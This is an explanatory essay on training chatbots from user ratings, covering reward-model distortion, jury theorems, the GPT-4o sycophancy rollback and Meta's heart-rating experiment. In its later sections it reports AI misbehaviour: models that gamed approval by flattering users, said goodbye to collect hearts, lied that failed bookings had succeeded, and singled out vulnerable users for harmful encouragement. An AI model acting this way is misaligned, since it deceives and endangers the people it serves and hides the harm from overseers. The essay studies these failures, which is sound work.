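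The closeness penalty makes the guarantee much worse. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question: a detailed explanation, a brief one and a conspiracy theory. Nearly all users get a benefit of 1 from the detailed explanation, 0.1 from the brief one and 0 from the conspiracy theory. One user in 5,000 gets a benefit of 1 from the conspiracy theory and 0 from the others. Nearly all the comparisons in the training data include the detailed explanation. With s = 10, both of the other answers almost always lose to it, but the conspiracy theory loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. The reward model therefore scores the conspiracy theory above the brief explanation.

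This would do no harm if the chatbot could give the detailed explanation. But suppose the starting model almost never wrote such answers, and the penalty prevents it from moving that far. Training then favours the conspiracy theory over the brief explanation, although the brief explanation has about 500 times the average benefit. Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst case grows exponentially with s. If the selection of pairs for comparison is lopsided enough, the worst case has no limit.

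This case is less alarming for user feedback than it looks, because it depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Chatbot users rate that chatbot's own answers, so the mismatch should be small unless the company reuses old ratings to train a different model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be without a mismatch. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study the roles of the mismatch and of *reward clipping*, a limit on how large a reward can get. They reach a more favourable view of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training through a reward model. In their subtitle they call it "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does reasonably well at raising average benefit.

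Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which does not give each answer a single score. It treats training as a game in which two versions of the model answer the same prompt, and the version whose answer more raters prefer wins. The goal is a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. This method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the closeness penalty. But it does nothing to limit the influence of a mistaken majority. In the example with three answers about planets, Mercury beats both of the others, so without a penalty the trained model would always answer Mercury.

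More informative feedback would address the cause of the problem. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out what types of people make up the population. Response times may also help, since people may take longer to choose when they have no strong preference. But a company can only use two comparisons this way if it knows that the same person made both, which is harder once it has separated feedback from user IDs.

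### Separate scores for groups and individuals

A developer can also avoid reducing a disagreement to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores. They used a public set of comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the models were not given this distinction. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. A model that ranked answers by the bottom of their range did so in 13%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without this cautious ranking, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32% of cases, so using a range did not by itself reduce the errors.

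A range can show developers where raters disagree, but not who is right. Mercury and Venus would both get wide ranges in a divided population. Ranking answers by the bottom of their ranges could favour an evasive answer that neither side minded.

Other methods divide the raters into groups, by demographic data or by patterns in their ratings, and train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues list several ways a chatbot can use these models. It can present several answers side by side, write a statement that most groups would accept, pick one group's model at random each time, or give each user the answers that suit their group. Presenting several answers keeps a minority view visible, which is useful for questions about values, but on a factual question, such as which planet is hottest, it would present a mistake as one of two reasonable opinions.

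MaxMin-RLHF, which Kleine Buening and colleagues describe briefly, trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This protects minorities like the low-income students, but it can also give a tiny group disproportionate influence. Suppose 1% of raters want to hear that the Earth is flat, the rest want to hear that it is round, and each group is satisfied only by its own answer. The method would make the model say "flat" half the time, whatever the groups' sizes, because that satisfies both groups equally and any other split would leave one of them worse off.

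Personalised reward models treat each user as having their own reward function. Few people give enough ratings to train a separate model, so developers assume that people's tastes are combinations of a small number of common components. A handful of ratings is then enough to estimate how much weight a user gives each component. A small add-on can adapt a shared chatbot to that user.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls to limit how far it should go. A user who rewards every mention of Mercury would teach a personalised chatbot to keep mentioning Mercury, and other people's ratings would no longer correct it.

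Separate reward models can do better or worse than a shared one, depending on whether the majority is right. Suppose again that 60% of users prefer Mercury, that both answers were equally likely at the start, and that β = 0.1. With a shared reward model, the system gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time, even to the 40% who preferred Venus. With separate models, it would give the wrong answer only to the 60% who already believed it. If 60% of users preferred Venus instead, the system would be wrong about 2% of the time with a shared model, but with separate models it would keep telling 40% of users that the hottest planet is Mercury.

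## When a majority's approval is evidence of truth

People who worry about training on user feedback usually fear that a mistaken majority will mislead everyone. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training treats users' approval as evidence that an answer is good.
2. A crowd can approve of a falsehood.
3. Therefore, training on a crowd's approval teaches the model the falsehood.

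The belief that the Earth is flat is a useful test of this argument, because it is certainly false and has committed supporters.

The first premise describes the method accurately. Conitzer and colleagues explain that RLHF assumes a true reward exists and that people's ratings reflect it, apart from random noise. If a thousand members of a flat-Earth forum gave a thumbs-up to an answer that called the Earth flat, training would treat their ratings as a thousand slightly noisy measurements of the answer's quality. The second premise is hard to dispute, since members of such a forum would presumably give that answer a thumbs-up.

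But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises. The forum's members would also have to supply most of the ratings on the Earth's shape, and those ratings would have to outweigh everything else that affects the model's answer, including its pre-training and any separate score for accuracy.

Conitzer and colleagues are fairly optimistic that training is right to treat approval as evidence. They expect feedback from a wider range of people to be more accurate about truthfulness, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They base this on research into *epistemic democracy*, the study of voting as a way of finding out what is true, whose central result is a theorem about juries.

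### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the voters are independent, so one voter being right doesn't make another more likely to be right. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group, and its chance of being correct approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

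List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how quickly this happens. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the other two follow by symmetry.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Correct majority, 11 voters | Correct majority, 101 voters | Correct majority, 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
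| 40% | 25% | 2% | almost 0% |

If each of 101 independent voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second, so a company can't make up for a common misconception by collecting more ratings.

List and Goodin also proved a version for more than two answers, which only requires each voter to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any single wrong one. Suppose 30% of users would name Venus as the hottest planet, and the others guess evenly among the remaining seven planets, so that each gets 10%. In a large group, Venus is almost certain to come first even though 70% of the voters are wrong, because the wrong votes are split. But if a common misconception leads 45% to name Mercury while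 30% name Venus, a large group will almost certainly choose Mercury.

People are also better at some questions than others. Suppose users ask a chatbot 1,000 factual questions. On 900 of them, each user has a 60% chance of knowing the right answer. On the other 100, which involve popular misconceptions, each user has only a 40% chance. A single user would get about 580 of the 1,000 right, while majority votes among 101 independent users would get about 883 right. But on the 100 misconceptions, the single user would get about 40 right and the majority only about two.

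A company that looked only at overall accuracy would see a great success. Crowds can therefore be generally wise and still be reliably wrong about particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that fits this pattern. If people are more often competent than not, larger groups do better on average but never become infallible. Standard ratings don't show which questions belong to the difficult hundred. The "surprisingly popular" method tries to find out by also asking people how they expect others to answer.

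### Errors with a common source

Condorcet's theorem depends heavily on votes being independent, and chatbot ratings may not be, even though users rate in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot only stops one vote from influencing another. Votes can still go wrong together if the voters have read the same newspaper, learned the same concepts at school or listened to the same dishonest witness. Users who think Mercury is the hottest planet have probably never discussed it with each other, but they may all have reasoned that the planet closest to the Sun must be the hottest.

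In Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, and later work, economists and political scientists allowed for correlations between voters. Such models have usually kept Condorcet's conclusion as long as the correlations aren't too high. But a correlation that looks small can do a lot of damage in a large crowd. If every pair of n voters has a correlation of ρ, the share of correct votes is only as stable as it would be among

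n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about ten independent ones by this measure, and so are a million. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand are worth about 91, and no crowd is ever worth more than 100.

Adding people to a group whose judgements are correlated can make the group less reliable. Kaniovski (2008) proved that this can happen until the group reaches a certain size, after which adding more people helps.

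Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that a suitable voting rule still leads a very large crowd to the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the crowd grows. Covariance measures how far voters' judgements vary together. It becomes small if people copy opinions only from others in their household, because two people chosen at random from a large city are almost certainly from different households and therefore independent. It doesn't if everyone in the city learned about the planets from the same television programme, because adding people then doesn't reduce the correlation.

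Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, studied the second kind of case. Their jurors all see the same evidence and judge it separately, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. With enough jurors, the majority almost always reaches the best interpretation of the evidence. But the evidence itself may be misleading. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for example, even the best interpretation may lead to the wrong verdict. Dietrich and List proved that, as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it beyond that.

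The evidence chatbot users share often includes the chatbot's own answer. Most people who ask which planet is hottest don't know. If the chatbot gives a wrong but well-argued answer, the same argument may persuade thousands of them, and their ratings then measure how convincing it was. Such ratings differ from votes by people who came with their own information.

Ratings are better evidence when users can test an answer for themselves. If a thousand programmers each run a suggested command on their own computer and 800 report that it worked, their reports amount to close to a thousand separate tests. These tests could still share a flaw, for instance if the command seems to work but deletes a file that nobody checks. Ratings are therefore stronger evidence of the truth on some subjects than on others, even when the same people give them.

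### Eight hundred votes for a flat Earth

Suppose a company collects 1,000 ratings in which users choose between an answer that calls the Earth flat and one that calls it round. Of these, 800 favour the flat Earth. To work out what this says about the Earth, one can use Bayes' rule:

odds after the votes = odds before the votes × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these votes if the Earth is flat, divided by their probability if it is round. If the raters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a vote for "flat" is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if the Earth is flat as if it is round, so it multiplies the ratio by 1.5. A vote for "round" divides the ratio by 1.5. The 200 votes for "round" cancel 200 of the votes for "flat" and leave 600, so the ratio is 1.5 to the power 600, or about 4.5 × 10^105. Anyone who accepted this calculation would have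 to conclude that the Earth is flat, even if they had been almost certain that it is round.

The calculation makes faulty assumptions about the raters, starting with their 60% accuracy, which is inconsistent with the votes. A thousand independent raters with that accuracy would cast about 600 votes for "flat" if the Earth were flat and about 400 if it were round, give or take a few dozen, and would almost never cast 800 in either case.

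Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, propose using the result of a vote to infer how reliable the voters are. If a large group of independent voters splits 80 to 20 in favour of the Earth being flat, each of them must be right either about 80% of the time or about 20% of the time. We can't tell which from the votes alone, because this split is equally probable if the Earth is flat and the voters are good judges, or if it is round and they are bad ones. Deciding between the two requires other information about the voters or the Earth.

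Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 99% chance that the raters are the good judges and a 1% chance that they are the bad ones. The votes then multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 99, so odds of one in a billion become about one in ten million. Allowing a 1% chance that the raters are systematically wrong has reduced the likelihood ratio from a 106-digit number to 99.

Shared evidence also limits the ratio. Suppose all the raters formed their opinion from one video, made by someone who gets such questions right 75% of the time. Their votes reveal little beyond what the video said, so the votes can multiply the odds by at most 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the raters belong to a forum whose members would have voted for "flat" whatever the Earth's shape, the votes are equally probable either way and carry no information about it.

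| Assumption about the 1,000 raters | Effect of the 800 votes on the odds of a flat Earth |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | multiplied by about 4.5 × 10^105 |
| Independent, 99% likely to be right 80% of the time and 1% likely to be right 20% of the time | multiplied by 99 |
| All relying on one video that is right 75% of the time | multiplied by at most 3 |
| Certain to vote the same way whatever the Earth's shape | unchanged |

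A reward model makes none of these calculations. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80/20 split produces a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.4, in every row of the table. More ratings with the same split make the estimate more precise but don't increase the difference. The reward model's output therefore never reaches the level of certainty implied by the first row, but the model also gives the flat-Earth answer the same lead whether the raters had measured the Earth's curvature or all belonged to one forum.

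A very one-sided result can be a reason for suspicion. Goodin and Estlund give the example of the US Senate's near-unanimous vote for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military force in Vietnam. They find it hard to believe that the senators were almost perfectly reliable on such a question, or almost perfectly unreliable. The more plausible explanation is that the senators all relied on President Johnson's false account of events.

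This test for bad ratings is limited, however, because well-informed people would vote almost unanimously that the Earth is round. To tell such a vote from a near-unanimous mistake, the company needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a reliable reference work or knowledge of where the raters got their opinions.

### How a rare belief can win the ratings

Few people hold the most absurd beliefs, which is a serious objection to the argument about flat-Earth ratings. According to YouGov's *Just 66% of millennials firmly believe that the earth is round*, 84% of Americans believed the Earth was round. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to say it was flat, and only 4% of them did.

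Later surveys found more support for a flat Earth. IFLScience reported that about 10% of the American adults in a 2021 survey thought the Earth was flat and 9% were unsure. When the Carsey School of Public Policy at the University of New Hampshire surveyed 1,134 adults in 2025, 24% agreed that the Earth was flat or were unsure. The share that agreed had hardly changed since 2021.

Some of this support may come from the wording of the survey questions. People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey shows them, especially if they aren't paying attention. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, tested dozens of questions in two versions, one in which agreeing meant accepting a conspiracy theory and one in which it meant rejecting it. The first version made the theories look up to 50% more popular. At that rate, a theory with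 10% support in the first version could have about 7% in the second.

Other claims without scientific support are much more widespread. In the 2025 survey, 38% agreed that governments were hiding evidence about UFOs and alien visitors, 37% were unsure, and about 25% disagreed. Roughly 60% of those who took a side therefore believed in a cover-up, though the Carsey School notes that some may have been thinking of secret aircraft rather than aliens. Still, believers could outnumber sceptics among raters on such a question without any organised effort. Only 9% agreed that rabies vaccination can cause autism in dogs, but in a 2023 study the school cites, which used different wording, 37% thought that it might cause autism in pets.

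Even a rare belief can be the majority view among people who rate answers on its subject. Most users never ask a chatbot about the shape of the Earth, and most of those who do won't rate the answer. Suppose 10% of users believe the Earth is flat. If they are five times as likely as other users to ask about its shape, and four times as likely to rate the answer, each believer supplies on average 20 times as many ratings as a non-believer, and believers give about 69% of the ratings on this topic. They are then a *local majority*, a minority of users who make up most of the people rating answers on one subject.

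The next table shows how many ratings the average believer would have to supply for each one from the average non-believer, assuming that believers always rate in favour of the claim and everyone else always rates against it.

| Share of users who believe the claim | To reach half the ratings | To reach 80% of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 times | 96 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 36 times |
| 38% | 1.6 times | 6.5 times |

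A Carsey School survey provides some evidence for part of this mechanism. People who would consult a program like ChatGPT about a scientific topic were more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs. The pattern was stronger for people who would look on social media, who were around three times as likely to agree with each of six such beliefs. The mix of people who use chatbots for science therefore probably falls well short of the ninefold difference that a belief held by 10% would need. Believers would have to make up the rest by raising the subject more often or rating more readily, and the survey didn't measure either.

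People who enjoy debunking the flat Earth may ask about it just as often as believers do. Schoolchildren also ask about the Earth's shape, and most would presumably be content with a correct answer. Flat-Earth believers could be a local majority among the people who ask, but nobody seems to have measured this. A local majority is much more likely for the belief that the government is keeping secrets about UFOs, because it requires only a small difference in behaviour between believers and everyone else.

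The number of ratings can be very small. Han and colleagues reported a rate of one heart per thousand messages for Meta's chatbot. At that rate, 20,000 answers about the shape of the Earth would receive about 20 hearts, and 16 enthusiasts could give 80% of them.

However, a reward model generalises across topics. If accurate answers get high ratings in astronomy, geography and travel, it may give the round Earth a high score despite what those sixteen people prefer. It could also learn that users like answers that agree with them. An AI trained on it would then be sycophantic, telling believers that the Earth is flat and everyone else that it is round.

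### The resistance of pre-training

Text about satellites, time zones, flights and eclipses assumes a round Earth, so a model has been trained on much evidence against a flat Earth before it receives any ratings. The penalty β preserves some of this knowledge during preference tuning.

Suppose the original model calls the Earth flat in one answer out of a million. If 80% of raters prefer the flat-Earth answer, training to the optimum multiplies its odds by 4 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model would call the Earth flat about four times in a million, too rarely for anyone to notice. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about a million, so the model would do so about half the time.

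If user feedback has a weight of 0.3 and the other scores are neutral, the multiplier falls to 64, and the flat-Earth answer appears about once in 16,000 answers. An accuracy score with the remaining weight of 0.7 would cancel the raters' preference if it scored the round-Earth answer about 0.6 higher than the flat-Earth answer.

The chatbot also has to give the flat-Earth answer before anyone can reward it. If it does so once in a million answers about the Earth's shape, and users heart one message in a thousand, the company would need about a billion such answers to collect one heart for it. Users could get around this by asking the chatbot to argue that the Earth is flat and then approving the answer. But those ratings would be for a different prompt, and the reward model might learn only that people like the chatbot to follow instructions.

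A vague answer is easier to reinforce than a plainly false one. Suppose the original model replies evasively in 1% of cases, perhaps by saying that people hold different views about the Earth's shape. If 80% of raters prefer this to a plain statement that the Earth is round, the same settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.3) raise the share of evasive replies to about 39%. The flat-Earth answer, which starts at one in a million, barely appears. Believers who give a thumbs-down to round-Earth answers may therefore be more likely to make a chatbot noncommittal than to make it say the Earth is flat.

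The penalty does less to stop popular misconceptions, such as the belief in a UFO cover-up, which most raters may also hold. The three-step argument is therefore weakest for the claim that the Earth is flat and considerably stronger for plausible-sounding errors that many people believe.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

All this assumes that there is a correct answer regardless of what people think, as there is about the Earth's shape. Many ratings concern other matters, such as whether a poem should rhyme, how blunt a chatbot should be about someone's business plan, or how much weight an answer about zoos should give to animal welfare.

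List and Goodin distinguish two reasons for accepting a majority's decision. Epistemic democrats value voting because it tends to produce the right answer, which exists independently of the vote. Procedural democrats hold that no such answer exists, and that an outcome is right because people reached it by a fair procedure. If most users want shorter answers, fairness to its users gives a company a reason to provide them, even though the majority hasn't discovered any fact about how long answers should be.

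Some questions of value may have correct answers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems don't require moral facts to exist independently of human beings. A society's shared standards could determine the correct answer, if they existed before the vote. Someone who accepts this can treat approval as evidence about moral questions, but still faces the problems of competence and shared error.

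How much correlated ratings should count depends on whether they are used as evidence of what is true or as a statement of what people want. Suppose a thousand people dislike blunt criticism because they all grew up with the same manners. Their ratings may be worth little more than one person's as evidence that blunt criticism is harmful. But if the aim is to give people what they want, all thousand ratings count, wherever the preference came from, because each person has to put up with the answers.

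The two reasons also differ on whether everyone's rating should count equally. For a question of fact, Bayes' rule gives an independent rater who is right 90% of the time about five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time (ln 9 compared with ln 1.5). A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their approval counts against an answer. Weighting raters this way would be insulting if the question were how polite a chatbot should be. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should follow the democratic norm of equal weight, since some raters have more experience than others.

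A fair procedure also has to include the right people, and a chatbot's answers can affect people who never rate them, including people who don't use the chatbot. If 60% of raters want a chatbot to mock a religious minority, this doesn't show that the mockery is good or that most of the people affected want it.

A single answer often addresses both kinds of question. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water depends partly on what fluoride does to teeth and partly on how much residents object to treatment they didn't choose. A majority's wishes matter only to the second part. Since a thumbs-up covers the whole answer, a company that wants to follow its users on values but not on facts has to ask about the two separately.

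## What training on approval does when nobody is attacking

Training on user feedback can go wrong even when every rater is sincere. The best-documented fault is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025 for this reason.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear to staff. To limit the damage, they changed the *system prompt* that night, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

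The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs ratings, a different use of memory and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

A company can cause such a shift by changing how it weights its training signals, even if what users like stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.75. At equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

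OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. The incident is therefore good evidence that thumbs ratings played a part, but not that they would have caused the problem alone.

OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called that decision wrong and said it would add tests for sycophancy. Since ratings had counted in both training and testing, a bias in them would also have raised the model's test results.

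### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of ratings better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of the heart score. They then randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight of heart score | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers | Wrongful refusals | Answers containing "bye" |
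|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The first result is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and may be too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. The second interval, from 19% to 37%, leaves little doubt that the training worked.

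The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores are on the usual scale, the drops mean annotators would prefer the answer from the version trained without hearts roughly 52% and 56% of the time. Unsafe answers to dangerous prompts became slightly more common, and wrongful refusals became slightly less common.

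The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because the reward model had learned that farewells attract hearts. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

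The reward model predicted hearts well, so poor prediction did not cause any of this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became less accurate or agreed more with users' opinions. Their experiment shows that training on approval can change a chatbot's manner towards everyone, but it provides little evidence about the chatbot's beliefs.

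### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users so they could study more harmful effects without exposing real people to them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained it with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

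They tried this in four settings, and in each the model learned to win approval in a harmful way within a few rounds:

- When users told it about a dangerous temptation, it encouraged them. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin would help him impress a food critic.
- When a booking failed, it said the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error message and disliked hearing about it.
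- When users were unsure about a harmful choice, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant, it played down the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it worked out their opinion from the question and agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for people seeking help with a temptation. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the temptation setting with only 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and still gave the others good advice.

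It could do this because it received notes on each user's history and character. In one comparison, a man called Mateo described shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also detect subtle differences in users' first messages or in how they reacted during the conversation, though this was sometimes harder.

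An average can hide harm of this kind. If the 2% of users who are vulnerable get dangerous advice and the other 98% get good advice, a review of 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Standard tests didn't help much either. After training, the models often scored no worse on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

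Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the model learned most of the harmful behaviour. But it did better on the benchmarks, so the remedy could give developers false confidence.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the scale and the negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined. The model could still learn, from borderline conversations that passed the filter, to encourage users when they discussed a temptation. In the booking task, it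 stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking. For example, it advised someone who asked about a film festival pass to try watching a shorter subtitled film first.

The results depend on how the simulated users were told to behave, so they don't measure what share of real users would reward such answers. Real companies also use larger models and several rewards. But the results show that the harmful ratings needn't come from a majority if the model can recognise the people who give them.

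### How much people prefer agreement

The concern that human approval rewards agreement became prominent in 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of sycophancy in chatbots. They found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that the earlier study found raters more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

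But agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid user claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human choices between answers. The choices were made by ordinary users in Chatbot Arena, crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment. A language model rated how valid each user's claim was and how strongly each answer agreed with it. In tests, the model's ratings of whether an answer showed inappropriate agreement matched people's ratings about 92% of the time.

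The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Source of the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified. Chatbot Arena, the collection most like ordinary user feedback, is an exception. The preference there was strongest when people defended an invalid moral position, though that result may rest on far fewer votes than the overall one, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues included any category with more than 100 examples. The preference in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 points for high-stakes ones.

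Training can greatly amplify a weak preference. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the two were equally agreeable in the rest. The more agreeable answer therefore won 59% of the comparisons in which agreeableness differed. If agreeableness were the only difference between two answers that were equally likely at first, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 would produce the more agreeable one about 97% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, and other rewards can counter the effect.

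If most users' claims are correct, most of the agreement they reward is appropriate. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and so agree with users who are wrong.

Experiments with live chatbots suggest that people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create different versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. They compared these with an ordinary version that had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

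In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so the lower ratings didn't reflect worse results. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary version, though with about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a small difference. A company guided by ratings like these would move away from the most accurate version, but not all the way to the most sycophantic.

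### How training strengthens the preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a message in which the user states a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. With the same penalty β as before, training to the optimum gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (A / C)

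Here A is the average of exp(reward/β) over the old model's agreeing answers, and C is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when A is larger than C. When β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, sycophancy usually increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

The results of stronger training depend much more on the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose that 10% of the old model's answers agree with the user, and the other 90% correct the user and have a reward of 0.2. Of the agreeing answers, 95% have a reward of 0, but 5% are so charming that they have a reward of 1. Correction therefore has the higher average reward. Weaker training, with β = 1, reduces agreement slightly, from 10% to 9%. Stronger training, with β = 0.1, raises it to about 94%, because the model learns to write the charming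 answers. A company could therefore check that its reward model favours correction on average and still end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

As with the flat Earth, training has little to amplify if the old model almost never agrees with the false belief.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They added a user's wrong guess or objection to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward for about 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.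 Training on approval can thus make a model less sycophantic where the reward model scores correction higher.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that ordinary users are more likely than independent annotators to reward agreement with a false belief. Someone who believes that Mercury is the hottest planet brings that misconception to both the question they ask and their rating of the answer, while an annotator chosen at random may not share it. They don't test this idea. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, and prove that a penalty of the right size would prevent sycophancy from growing while changing the trained model as little as possible. In practice, the company would need software that reliably detects both the false belief and the agreement.

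### Which stage of training is responsible

If approval were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during preference tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) on three small models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how much the models gave in to objections, agreed with opinions and protected users' self-image. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The larger increases in protecting users' self-image came earlier, when the models learned from examples of good answers. OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% at that stage, then to 87.9% after preference tuning.

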